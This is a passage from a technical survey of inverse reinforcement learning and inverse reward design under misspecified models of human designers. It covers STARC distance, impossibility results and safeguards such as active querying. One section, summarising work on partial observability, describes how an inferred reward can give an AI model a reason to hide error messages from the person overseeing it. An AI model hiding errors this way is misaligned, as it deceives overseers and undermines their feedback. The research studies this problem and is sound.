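They use a STARC distance instead, which compares how two rewards rank policies. To compute it, one removes the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking, rescales what remains to length 1 because overall scale doesn't affect the ranking either, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. The STARC distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the share of true reward that a system could lose, in the worst case, by optimising the wrong reward.

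Skalse and Abate call an assumed model ε-robust to a kind of person if, whatever that person's true reward, every reward that explains their behaviour under the model is within ε of it. The model must also be able to explain any behaviour that person might show, and for someone who does behave as the model assumes, any inferred reward must be within ε of the true one.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the standard noisily rational models tolerate exactly those people who behave as the model would predict for some reward within ε of their true one. A systematic mistake is therefore tolerable if it makes someone act as if they wanted something slightly different. The designer who overlooked the vase behaved just like a designer who doesn't care about vases, so the error in her inferred reward is as large as the importance of vases, which may be small or very large.

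Theorem 3 in this paper shows that if the system considers a wide enough set of rewards, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is robust to every small deviation from its predictions. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.001. With β = 1, she chooses tea 50.025% of the time, and if she preferred coffee by the same amount, she would choose tea 49.975% of the time. A deviation of 0.05 percentage points is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference, which is a STARC distance of 1.

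Such a weak preference may still be important, because behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward. Someone who cares a great deal but acts erratically looks the same as someone who hardly cares. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help either, because adding a large constant can meet the requirement without affecting any decision, and the tiny preference still determines every decision.

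### The wrong discount factor

Theorem 4 is about a system that assumes the wrong discount factor. The appendix explains it with a three-state example in which a person can go straight from the start to the end or stop in between, perhaps at a café. Suppose her discount factor is 0.8, but the system assumes 0.9.

| | Straight to the end | Start to café | Café to end | Value of the café route at 0.9 | Value of the café route at 0.8 |
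|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Inferred reward with small numbers | 1 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Inferred reward with large numbers | 1 | 8.95 | −9.5 | 0.40 | 1.35 |

The café route is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to her and the direct route is worth 1, so she usually goes straight to the end. Both inferred rewards give the café route a value of 0.40 at the assumed discount factor, so both fit her behaviour perfectly. But if a robot acts on the large numbers with her real discount factor of 0.8, the café route is worth 1.35 and the robot goes to the café.

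The large numbers come from adding 0.9x to the first leg and subtracting x from the second, here with x = 10. This change, called potential shaping, never alters the ranking of policies when the discount factor is 0.9. At 0.8, it changes the value of the café route by 0.1x. If the system's discount factor were off by only 0.001, an x of 1,000 would change the value by the same amount, which is why the size of the error doesn't matter in the theorem.

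Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factors differ at all, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for every environment in which actions affect what happens next, and for any discount factor used to compare the rewards. The 0.5 threshold makes sense because a large positive x and a large negative x give two rewards that fit equally well but are almost opposite, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the true reward can't be much closer than 0.5 to both.

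Under the paper's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards. The paper describes this as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two rewards are almost unrelated, but orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. An error of 60° is still large, though the rewards would be partly related.

Theorem 5 gives the same result for a wrong belief about where actions lead. In the paper's example, a person on a slippery grid who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. With matching numbers for the other directions, both rewards produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where every move succeeds, she goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

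Skalse and Abate proved in an earlier paper (2023) that a wrong β is harmless by this measure. If a person's β is 10 and the system assumes 5, it infers a reward twice as large as the true one, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

### Why the theorems disagree

In the café example, x can take any value without affecting how well the reward fits. The log-probability is flat along x, so c is zero and the bound from Hong and colleagues is infinite. They avoid the problem by assuming that only one reward fits best, and they treat ambiguity as a separate issue from a wrong model. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases violate this assumption. Their Theorems 4 and 5 depend on how ambiguity and a wrong model interact, since ambiguity that is harmless under the right model becomes harmful under a slightly wrong one.

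The size of the error in the tea example depends on the choice of distance. If the system infers a preference of 0.001 for coffee when the person has an equally strong preference for tea, the ordinary error is only 0.002, but the STARC distance is 1. If a robot will fetch drinks all day based on this inference, the STARC distance is the better guide to what will happen.

The guarantees also differ in scope. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for a person's actual reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward in the set. A single bad pair of rewards violates that requirement, so, as they acknowledge, a model can fail their test even though the system would learn a good reward in most cases. If the true and inferred rewards are both likely to lie in some smaller set, the model only has to be robust on that set. For example, a system whose prior favours small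 numbers would choose −0.05 and 0.5 for the two legs of the café route over 8.95 and −9.5.

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards in this way might avoid the results of Theorems 4 and 5. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward. If a robot has no feature for the distance to a person's body, its set of rewards is small but excludes any true reward that depends on that distance.

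### When the expert acts on a nearby reward

Skalse and Abate's longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines these results with those of three other conference papers and treats ambiguity and wrong models in a single framework. They analyse models of behaviour rather than particular algorithms, so their results apply to any algorithm that uses one of those models. They also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models can cause large reward errors but that the errors shrink as the models improve. This fits the experiments by Hong and colleagues, and it means that the pessimistic theorems do not describe what happens in every test.

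In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the ambiguity with a system that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. This can help because a change in the reward that doesn't affect the best behaviour in one environment may affect it in another. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, as is usual in inverse reward design.

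In one test, the system learned from 100 demonstrations and then planned in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss of true reward averaged 0.18 when the demonstrations came from a single environment and 0.03 when the system chose among ten varied environments. With a more uneven set of training environments, the loss fell less, from 0.24 to 0.13.

An appendix deals with an expert whom the system models wrongly. It assumes that in every training environment she behaves exactly as a correctly modelled expert would for some reward close to her true one, which is much like the condition in Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1. Up to a constant factor, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward is then at most

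(a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + ε_mis

where ε_mis is the most true reward the expert herself loses in any training environment. The inferred reward therefore transfers about as well as the expert performs. More demonstrations reduce the first term but leave her own mistake in place, as in the two-goal example, although here the mistake has a known limit.

The guarantee covers only extremely small mistakes. The reward the expert appears to follow must be within 1/K of her true reward, counting only differences that demonstrations could reveal. K grows with the square of the demonstration length. With the settings in the paper's experiments, K is 20 × 100 × 101 = 202,000, so the two rewards could differ by at most about 0.000005, while the weight vector can have a length of up to 1. This limit may be stricter than necessary, since Villin and colleagues found that another of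 the theory's requirements, a long initial phase of unselective demonstrations, was unnecessary in practice. But their experiments don't test the limit for wrongly modelled experts, because every demonstration came from an expert who was optimal for the true reward.

A wrong β does worsen the robot's performance in this setting, and the loss grows with the square of the relative error. The robot acts noisily, but more consistently when the inferred rewards are larger, so its behaviour depends on the size of the rewards as well as on how they rank policies.

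### What carries over to inverse reward design

If we approximate a proxy's behaviour as β demonstrations, inverse reward design becomes a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the theorems can apply to it. The demonstrator is then the designer together with the planner that carries out her proxy.

Log-concavity is easy to check here, although Skalse and Abate criticise it as opaque in general. With linear rewards, the log-probability of one demonstration is w · φ̃ minus the logarithm of the normalising constant, which is always concave in the weights w. It falls more steeply in directions where the feature totals vary more among the paths that are likely under the model. Different paths cross different amounts of grass, so the curve for the grass weight has a peak, but no training path touches lava, so the curve for the lava weight is flat. The bound can cover grass if one leaves lava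 out of the calculation, much as Villin and colleagues leave out directions that no demonstration could reveal.

The exact version is only analogous to inverse reinforcement learning, because the system sees a single choice from a list of proxies rather than a series of actions in different states. The argument for the bound still works, since the designer model also describes a noisily rational choice with linear rewards. The table of values for λ is an example. But the bound describes where the inference settles after many designs, and with only one proxy the prior can matter as much as the evidence.

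In the exact version, the discount factor and the dynamics matter only for predicting how the robot would behave under each proxy, so Theorems 4 and 5 have no such direct counterpart. If the system has them wrong, it may assume the designer approved behaviour she never saw, but the theorems don't show how much this would distort the inferred reward.

Linear rewards with few features may avoid the worst cases of both theorems. The café example works because each leg has its own reward. If both legs are dirt paths, they share one weight, so the designer can't raise the reward for one and lower it for the other. Alice's weights for grass and dirt allow few such offsetting changes.

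However, the protection depends on the features. A reward for progress towards the target, which is common in driving, is a form of potential shaping if rewards aren't discounted. A reward function with a separate feature for every possible move would be as flexible as Theorem 4 requires.

The result that a wrong β is harmless carries over only partly. In the approximation, changing β does not change the best-fitting reward, but it makes the posterior wider or narrower. A β that is too high makes the posterior too narrow, which can still remove a cautious planner's protection, as in the two-goal example.

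More fundamentally, the reassuring results require the person's behaviour to be close to what the model predicts. A planner can turn a small error in a proxy into a large change in behaviour. Participant P23's reward keeps the agent at the water when the food is nine steps away. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty were 0.47 instead of 0.50, a successful trip to the food would earn 13.28, compared with 13.16 for drinking for the same 28 steps. A designer's numbers can be nearly right and still produce behaviour very different from what she wants. Theorem 3 of Hong and colleagues gives little reassurance here, because the divergence depends on behaviour.

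Their result on myopia doesn't cover myopic reward writing either. It describes a person who acts on a low discount factor and takes the nearby waypoint because the distant goal counts for little. P25 only wrote the rewards, and the trouble came when the agent added them up, so a system that corrected for a low discount factor would be correcting the wrong mistake.

For reward writers, the divergence has to be estimated from data on the rewards they actually write. As a rough illustration, suppose again that every invalid reward from the 30 experts counts as a D. In the easiest layout, the system infers a λ of 0.28 and the bound allows at most 0.42, so the agent still goes to eat. In the hardest layout, the system infers a λ of 0.63 and the agent drinks forever. The bound is then 1.30, which is too high to rule out any blend of the two goals.

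## Can the system learn the designer's bias along with her goal?

To correct a wrong designer model, the system has to learn how the designer errs as well as what she wants, and it can't learn both from the evidence alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any goal fits any behaviour if the system can suppose a suitable bias. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't identify the right combination of goal and bias. The system therefore needs an assumption about people that doesn't come from the data. Several such assumptions work in theory or in simulation, but they are hard to justify for someone who writes rewards.

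### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, and they describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

They assume the system already knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict everything she would do. It would then learn nothing from more observations, so any remaining doubt about her goal can't come from a lack of data.

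Their Theorem 1 shows that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. For example, someone who walks to work every day may love walking, or she may hate it and have a planner that makes her walk anyway.

If every reward between −1 and 1 remains possible, no plan can guarantee that the robot loses less than half of the most it could lose. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose a robot has to turn left or right, and one turn is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which. A wrong turn loses 2. If the robot tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever turn she wants, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

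Worst-case planning doesn't solve this problem. If the sampled rewards include a reward and its exact negative, any plan that scores higher than the reference behaviour under one scores lower under the other. The planner therefore sticks to the reference behaviour, even if that behaviour is unsafe.

### Three explanations that explain nothing

Some compatible pairs are little more than a restatement of what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

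| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π for any reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She always does what she likes least |

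Negating both the planner and the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour also gives a pair that fits. The negated planner treats every reward as its opposite, so it produces the same behaviour when given the opposite of her goal. A chess player who wants to win but has a few bad habits would therefore play the same games as one who wants to lose but plans as if trying to win, with the same bad habits.

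### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They argue as follows:

- Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
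- A degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever action the policy takes". It is therefore never much more complex than the policy.
- The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest compatible pairs.

This holds even if the true pair is the shortest description of her behaviour. Suppose she is myopic and wants to finish a paper. An indifferent planner can contain the instruction "do what a myopic person who wants to finish a paper would do, whatever the reward". This instruction is only slightly longer than the true description, and it leaves her goal completely undetermined.

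The argument depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which building the degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, for some small c. A language that abbreviated the true pair to "0" and made everything else very long would violate this condition, but its inventor would already need to know the true pair.

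The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but the true pair may be too. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a true pair ten bits shorter than a degenerate one would start out about 1,000 times as probable. The argument therefore also depends on the true pair being considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

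Their reasons are plausible. A full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind, so any account contains choices that her behaviour doesn't determine. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from biases, although many have tried.

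The problem of the negated pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. A pair and its negative have about the same complexity, and there is no reason to expect the true pair to contain fewer minus signs.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still scores as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

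### The same problem for written rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument adapts easily to people who write reward functions, a case they don't discuss. A writing rule, which turns a true reward and a training environment into a proxy reward, replaces the planner, and the proxy reward replaces the observed policy. Participant P25 in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote the proxy reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], and at least four kinds of designer could have written it.

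| Designer | True reward | Writing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | These four numbers | Write down the true reward |
| Perverse | These four numbers with the signs reversed | Write down the opposite of the true reward |
| Fixed-habit | Anything | Write these four numbers whatever the goal |
| Myopic | Time without hunger | Score each state by how good it looks at the moment |

In the literal account, the designer actually wants an agent that drinks forever. The literal, perverse and fixed-habit accounts can each be stated with only the four numbers and a short instruction. The myopic account is the most believable of the four, but it takes longer to state in full because its rule has to explain why P25 wrote 0.3 and not 0.25.

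The designer model in inverse reward design requires β to be positive, which excludes the perverse designer. If β in the two-goal example is −5 instead of 5, worse proxies become more likely. The probability of the drink proxy D rises from 0.047 to 0.953 if the designer wants the agent fed, and falls from 0.881 to 0.119 if she wants it free of thirst. A system that assigned equal probability to both values of β would give D a probability of 0.5 under either goal, so it would learn nothing about the goal from a single D. The evidence of 18.6 to 1 therefore depends on the assumption that designers try to get what they want, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the proxies. If the system allows a 1% chance that the designer is perverse, the evidence is still 15.5 to 1.

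### Proxies from several environments

Observing a person in enough different environments resolves some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it may not resolve the ambiguity between her bias and her goal. When a designer writes rewards for several environments, those rewards can rule out the crudest accounts of her bias and goal but not the others.

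Suppose the designer has one true reward and writes a separate proxy for each of several environments. If the proxies differ, she can't be a literal designer, since one true reward can't equal two different proxies. For the same reason, she can't be a perverse designer or one who writes the same numbers every time.

However, a designer's habit can depend on the environment. She might write one proxy for kitchens and another for gardens, whatever she wanted in either. This account fits any set of proxies and leaves her goal open. For every account that fits the proxies, a version with the opposite goal fits them too. If a myopic designer who wants the agent fed would have written all the proxies, so would a designer who wants it hungry but reverses her goal before applying the same myopic habit. The literal designer also becomes possible again if her true reward can vary between environments,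 so that she wants the agent to drink in one layout and eat in another.

If the proxies are all the same, they rule out none of these accounts. This may be common, because designers often reuse earlier rewards.

The system can learn more about a designer's bias when her goal changes than when the environment changes. If she writes the same reward values when she wants a well-fed agent and when she wants one that is never thirsty, she has a fixed habit. But the system can notice this only if it knows that her goal has changed, so it needs some knowledge of her goals before it can learn her bias.

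### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't by themselves establish what ought to be. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had addressed the same difficulty in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*.

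One approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but someone who could see her reasoning could tell which goal she had by whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

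The Hungry Thirsty study offers some evidence of this kind for reward designers, because its participants thought aloud. P25 explained the numbers by ranking the four states from best to worst, which fits a myopic designer and not someone who wants endless drinking. To use such explanations, a system has to assume that they describe how people really chose. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar problem for reading goals from the workings of a brain, because one would first have to know what its internal symbols mean.

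### Learning the bias from known goals

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's planners from data. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the system knows the person's true reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

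Under the known-rewards assumption, a neural network learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The system then keeps the planner fixed and looks for the reward that best explains the person's behaviour in each of 1,000 new tasks. Under the near-optimal assumption, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. The system then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

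Each task was a 14×14 grid with seven reward squares. Of the 12 simulated people, one was optimal and five had a bias: two forms of hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, overconfidence and underconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues planned with each inferred reward and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Method | Average score |
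|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The first three methods and the last two used the same kind of neural network, so the comparison isolates the effect of the assumptions. Learning the bias helped, but only with an assumption for choosing between combinations of bias and goal that fit the data equally well.

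The last method shows the impossibility result in practice. It recovered almost nothing of what people wanted, yet it predicted their actions better than the version that started from an optimal planner, so a system that chose its model of the designer by how well it predicted her would have chosen the wrong one. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the last method predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the other version. It also predicted better for the noise-free people who discounted hyperbolically, planned only a few steps ahead or were overconfident.

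Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases improves performance much less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduces it. For the optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1%, and the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner averaged about 96% for the six people without noise, most of whom were biased, but about 48% for the six noisy ones. The planner learned from known rewards averaged about 87% and 92% for the same two groups. Exact planning was therefore better only when people made no random errors, and real designers presumably make some.

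To learn a reward designer's bias in this way, researchers could give people a goal and record the rewards they write, as Booth and colleagues did. But all 30 of their participants had the same goal, so a fixed habit would explain the data as well as anything else. Learning how proxies depend on goals would require data from many goals, but the participants needed an hour to write one reward, and the network learned from thousands of simulated tasks. The system would also have to assume that people write rewards for an assigned goal the same way they do for their own.

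A system that assumes designers are near-optimal doesn't need to know any of their goals in advance, but the assumption is doubtful for the designers who most need correcting. These include the majority whose reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task failed in the hardest layout.

### When a known bias is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that if the system knows a person's bias, her goals are often easier to infer than a rational person's, because a biased person's behaviour can vary more with what she wants.

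They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, by altering the equation that a rational planner solves. The system knew exactly how each simulated person planned. In each of 20 random environments with ten states, it had to choose among 64 candidate rewards. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight kinds, each at its most informative strength, led to better inference than full rationality did. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. At other strengths, particularly extreme ones, many biases made the inference worse.

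A driving simulation by Chan and colleagues shows why a bias can help a system infer a person's goal. Each driver had one of four reward functions and had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The inference was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the true reward. The loss was 1.383 for a horizon of seven steps, 0.824 for five and 0.690 for three, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 25%, 44% and 50%. With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing, so the drivers who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about their goals.

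Noise can also reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone who always picks the better drink will choose tea every time, whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. A noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses tea 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more to her than coffee, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases noisy choices identify the reward completely while perfectly rational choices reveal nothing. But the system must know β and observe enough choices to estimate the percentages.

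The advantage disappears if the system has the wrong model. When it treated the biased people as noisily rational, its inference could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. An approximately correct model was often enough to avoid this. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming noisy rationality, and so did confusing two forms of myopia, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor.

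Similarly, written rewards can help the system infer a biased designer's goal only if she would write different proxies for different goals. The designer who writes D regardless of her goal gives the system no information about it, even if the system knows her habit perfectly. P25's numbers are more promising because they give 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty but only 0.3 for being hungry and not thirsty. A designer who cared only about thirst would have no reason to make that distinction, so food seems to matter to P25, even though the agent that follows these numbers never eats.

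The original designer model can't use this clue because it evaluates a proxy only by the behaviour it produces, so any two proxies that make the agent drink forever count as the same evidence. A model of how myopic designers choose their numbers could distinguish such proxies, but it would need some detail. P25 also scored freedom from thirst above freedom from hunger, and a crude model might treat freedom from thirst as a goal rather than a step towards eating.

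Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because researchers can't observe a real person's true reward. They add that asking her may not help, since biases can affect her report as well as her behaviour. A proxy reward is a report of this kind.

### What the designer believed

Some mistakes come from false or incomplete beliefs rather than bad planning. A system that knew what the designer believed could use those beliefs to interpret her reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this for people who compare an AI's actions but see only part of what it did.

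In one example, an AI assistant installs the programming language Python and may then try to install an add-on called NumPy. The log would show a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one, so if it mentions only Python, the assistant may have stopped there or also installed NumPy. The person's feedback on such a log reveals only an average of how much she values the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

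Suppose she gives NumPy a 40% chance and her feedback shows that the log is worth 3 to her. If other feedback shows that stopping after Python is worth 1, the system can solve

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × x = 3

and find that a successful installation is worth 6. If it wrongly believed that she gave NumPy a 50% chance, it would get 5. Lang and colleagues prove that when feedback and beliefs together determine the answer, a sufficiently small error about the beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The size of the effect depends on the case. If she gave NumPy only a 4% chance and the system assumed 5%, the answer would again be 5 instead of 6, although the error about her beliefs was only one percentage point.

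Sometimes even perfect knowledge of the designer's beliefs isn't enough to identify her goal. In another example, the assistant can run an installation normally or in a way that would hide any error messages. A successful installation produces the same log either way. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant used the hiding method, the system can raise its estimate of the value she places on success with that method by 8 and lower its estimate for normal success by 2 without changing the average value she expects. Her feedback fits the estimates before and after this change, but the changed estimates give the assistant a reason to hide errors.

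*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* extends this approach to features, which brings it closer to reward design. A person's rating of an outcome is the sum of her weights for the features she believes it has. The system needs the list of features, their actual strengths in each outcome, and the strengths she believes they have. It can then recover her values for all outcomes if combinations of her beliefs can reproduce every real combination of features. Otherwise, some weights may remain undetermined.

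In the paper's example, a reviewer rates pieces of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of four pieces contains a vulnerability, but she misses it. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings don't show how much she minds vulnerabilities, and a reward that favours them fits her ratings perfectly. If the system adds a fifth piece with a vulnerability she does notice, her ratings determine the weight she gives each of the four criteria. She still misses the other vulnerability, but the system accounts for her mistake and doesn't treat her rating as approval.

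The same reasoning applies to the designer who overlooked a vase. If she noticed a vase in another room and wrote the long-path proxy there, that would be 8-to-1 evidence that vases matter to her.

The system doesn't need an exact list of the features the designer thinks in. The paper proves that a richer model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. A richer model can leave more ambiguity than the true one, so the system may need more feedback to use it. The paper proposes, as future work, building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model.

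Models of the designer's beliefs most naturally describe overlooked features and false beliefs about the environment, such as confusing the two switches. They can also describe myopic reward writing if we treat it as a false belief about what the agent will do. P25 presumably expected the agent to drink when thirsty and then eat. A system that knew this could judge the proxy by that expected behaviour, which fits the goal of avoiding hunger, rather than by the endless drinking the proxy actually produces.

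The system would still need to find out what the designer expected, and Lang and colleagues say that how to specify a person's beliefs is an open question. Designers usually test their rewards, so the system could keep recordings of the test runs they watched as some evidence. The recordings might show P25's agent occasionally reaching the food, for example, but they would not show whether a designer who watched her robot take the short path had noticed the vase.

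## Which safeguards still work when the mistakes are patterned?

More designs from the same person reduce random mistakes but not patterned ones, and the system can't identify her pattern from her designs alone. A safeguard against systematic error therefore has to change either the evidence she gives or the weight the system puts on it. Researchers have tested several safeguards that change the evidence, but none of the tests was meant to study a designer with a persistent bias. The designer in the two-goal example can stand in for one. She wants the agent fed (goal A), not free of thirst (goal B), but may write proxy D (drink forever) instead of F (alternate between food and water).

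### One proxy for each environment

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer gives a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and the method multiplies the evidence from all of them. The main studies had 30 participants for a grid task and 60 for a robot-arm task, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants set the reward weights with sliders, once for each environment separately and once for all the environments together. Separate design saved time, led to better plans, and felt easier. Participants in the grid study rated it 5.49 on average for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for joint design.

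The researchers also ran the inference on the jointly written rewards, to check whether the better plans came from the inference rather than from splitting up the task. This improved the plans from the joint rewards, but the separate rewards still led to significantly smaller losses.

Further experiments, each with 80 people, tested when splitting helps. Splitting worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, a separate reward was about as hard to write as a joint one. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

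This pattern suggests that separate design mainly reduces random error. Someone balancing five weights across five environments will probably get some weights slightly wrong, and errors in different directions partly cancel when the system combines the proxies. A repeated bias doesn't cancel, and because the formula treats the proxies as independent, three Ds multiply the odds for B by about 6,400 even if a single habit produced all three.

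Separate environments can still help if the bias does damage in only some of them. Participant P23's Hungry Thirsty reward failed only in the four of the 12 layouts where food and water were far apart. If the two-goal scores held in every layout, P23's reward would count as eight Fs and four Ds, which favour A by about 140 to 1. With the same scores, P25's reward would favour B by more than 10¹⁵ to 1 if it makes the agent drink forever in all 12 layouts. In the two-goal example, a variety of environments corrects a systematic error only if the error produces a D in less than 41.6% of them.

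### Questions the system chooses

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the system offers the designer a small set of reward functions and asks which is best, then repeats this with new sets. It chooses the set with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty that would remain if the system knew her true reward

The second term keeps the system from asking questions to which even a designer with known goals would give an unpredictable answer.

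The paper's example is a flight-booking agent. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She writes a reward that penalises price and stops, and the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. The agent never wrongly chose an overnight flight in training, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one. With the active method, she would choose between two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so the system learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

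When the system asks the designer to choose among alternatives, the question can bring up a feature she left out because she had never needed to think about it. Because the system supplies the alternatives, it also doesn't have to guess which ones she considered, which removes a source of error in ordinary inverse reward design.

The tests of the method used simulated choices among 100 flights and a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better plans in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen questions did better still. But the simulated answers came from the same formula that the system used to interpret them, with the same β of 0.5, so they contained random error but no systematic error. In one test, the system wrongly assumed that the reward was linear, when it also depended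 on combinations of features. The system became confident and then planned badly in new environments.

The answers also come from the designer who wrote the original proxy. The researchers made sure she could answer each question by looking at the behaviour each reward produces, which would help a myopic designer. In some questions, though, she sets a few weights herself, and the paper allows her to do so without looking at the behaviour, so a myopic designer could repeat her usual mistake. A designer who does look at two paths but doesn't notice the vase on the shorter one gives the system further evidence, again at 18.6 to 1, that vases don't matter.

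Once the system is confidently wrong, the way it chooses questions makes the error harder to correct. In the two-goal example, with initial odds of 9 to 1 for A, the system expects to gain 0.26 bits of information from asking the designer to choose between F and D (a fair coin toss gives 1 bit). After the designer chooses D three times, it expects only 0.004 bits from the same question because it is almost certain of the answer. It will ask about something else, even though the designer's real goal is A.

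### Environments where the reward misbehaves

A system can show the designer a situation where her current reward is likely to fail, instead of asking her to compare rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats reward design as a series of revisions and lets the system choose the next test environment. The system samples candidate environments and proposes the one it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. The designer then writes a reward for that environment alone, or revises her reward so that it works in all the environments so far.

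The system for choosing environments was tested on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane past other cars and traffic cones. The reward has six features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance to the lane centre. With simulated designers, the environments the system chose led to better rewards than random environments or the most crowded ones. The system sometimes chose scenes that looked easy. One was an almost empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

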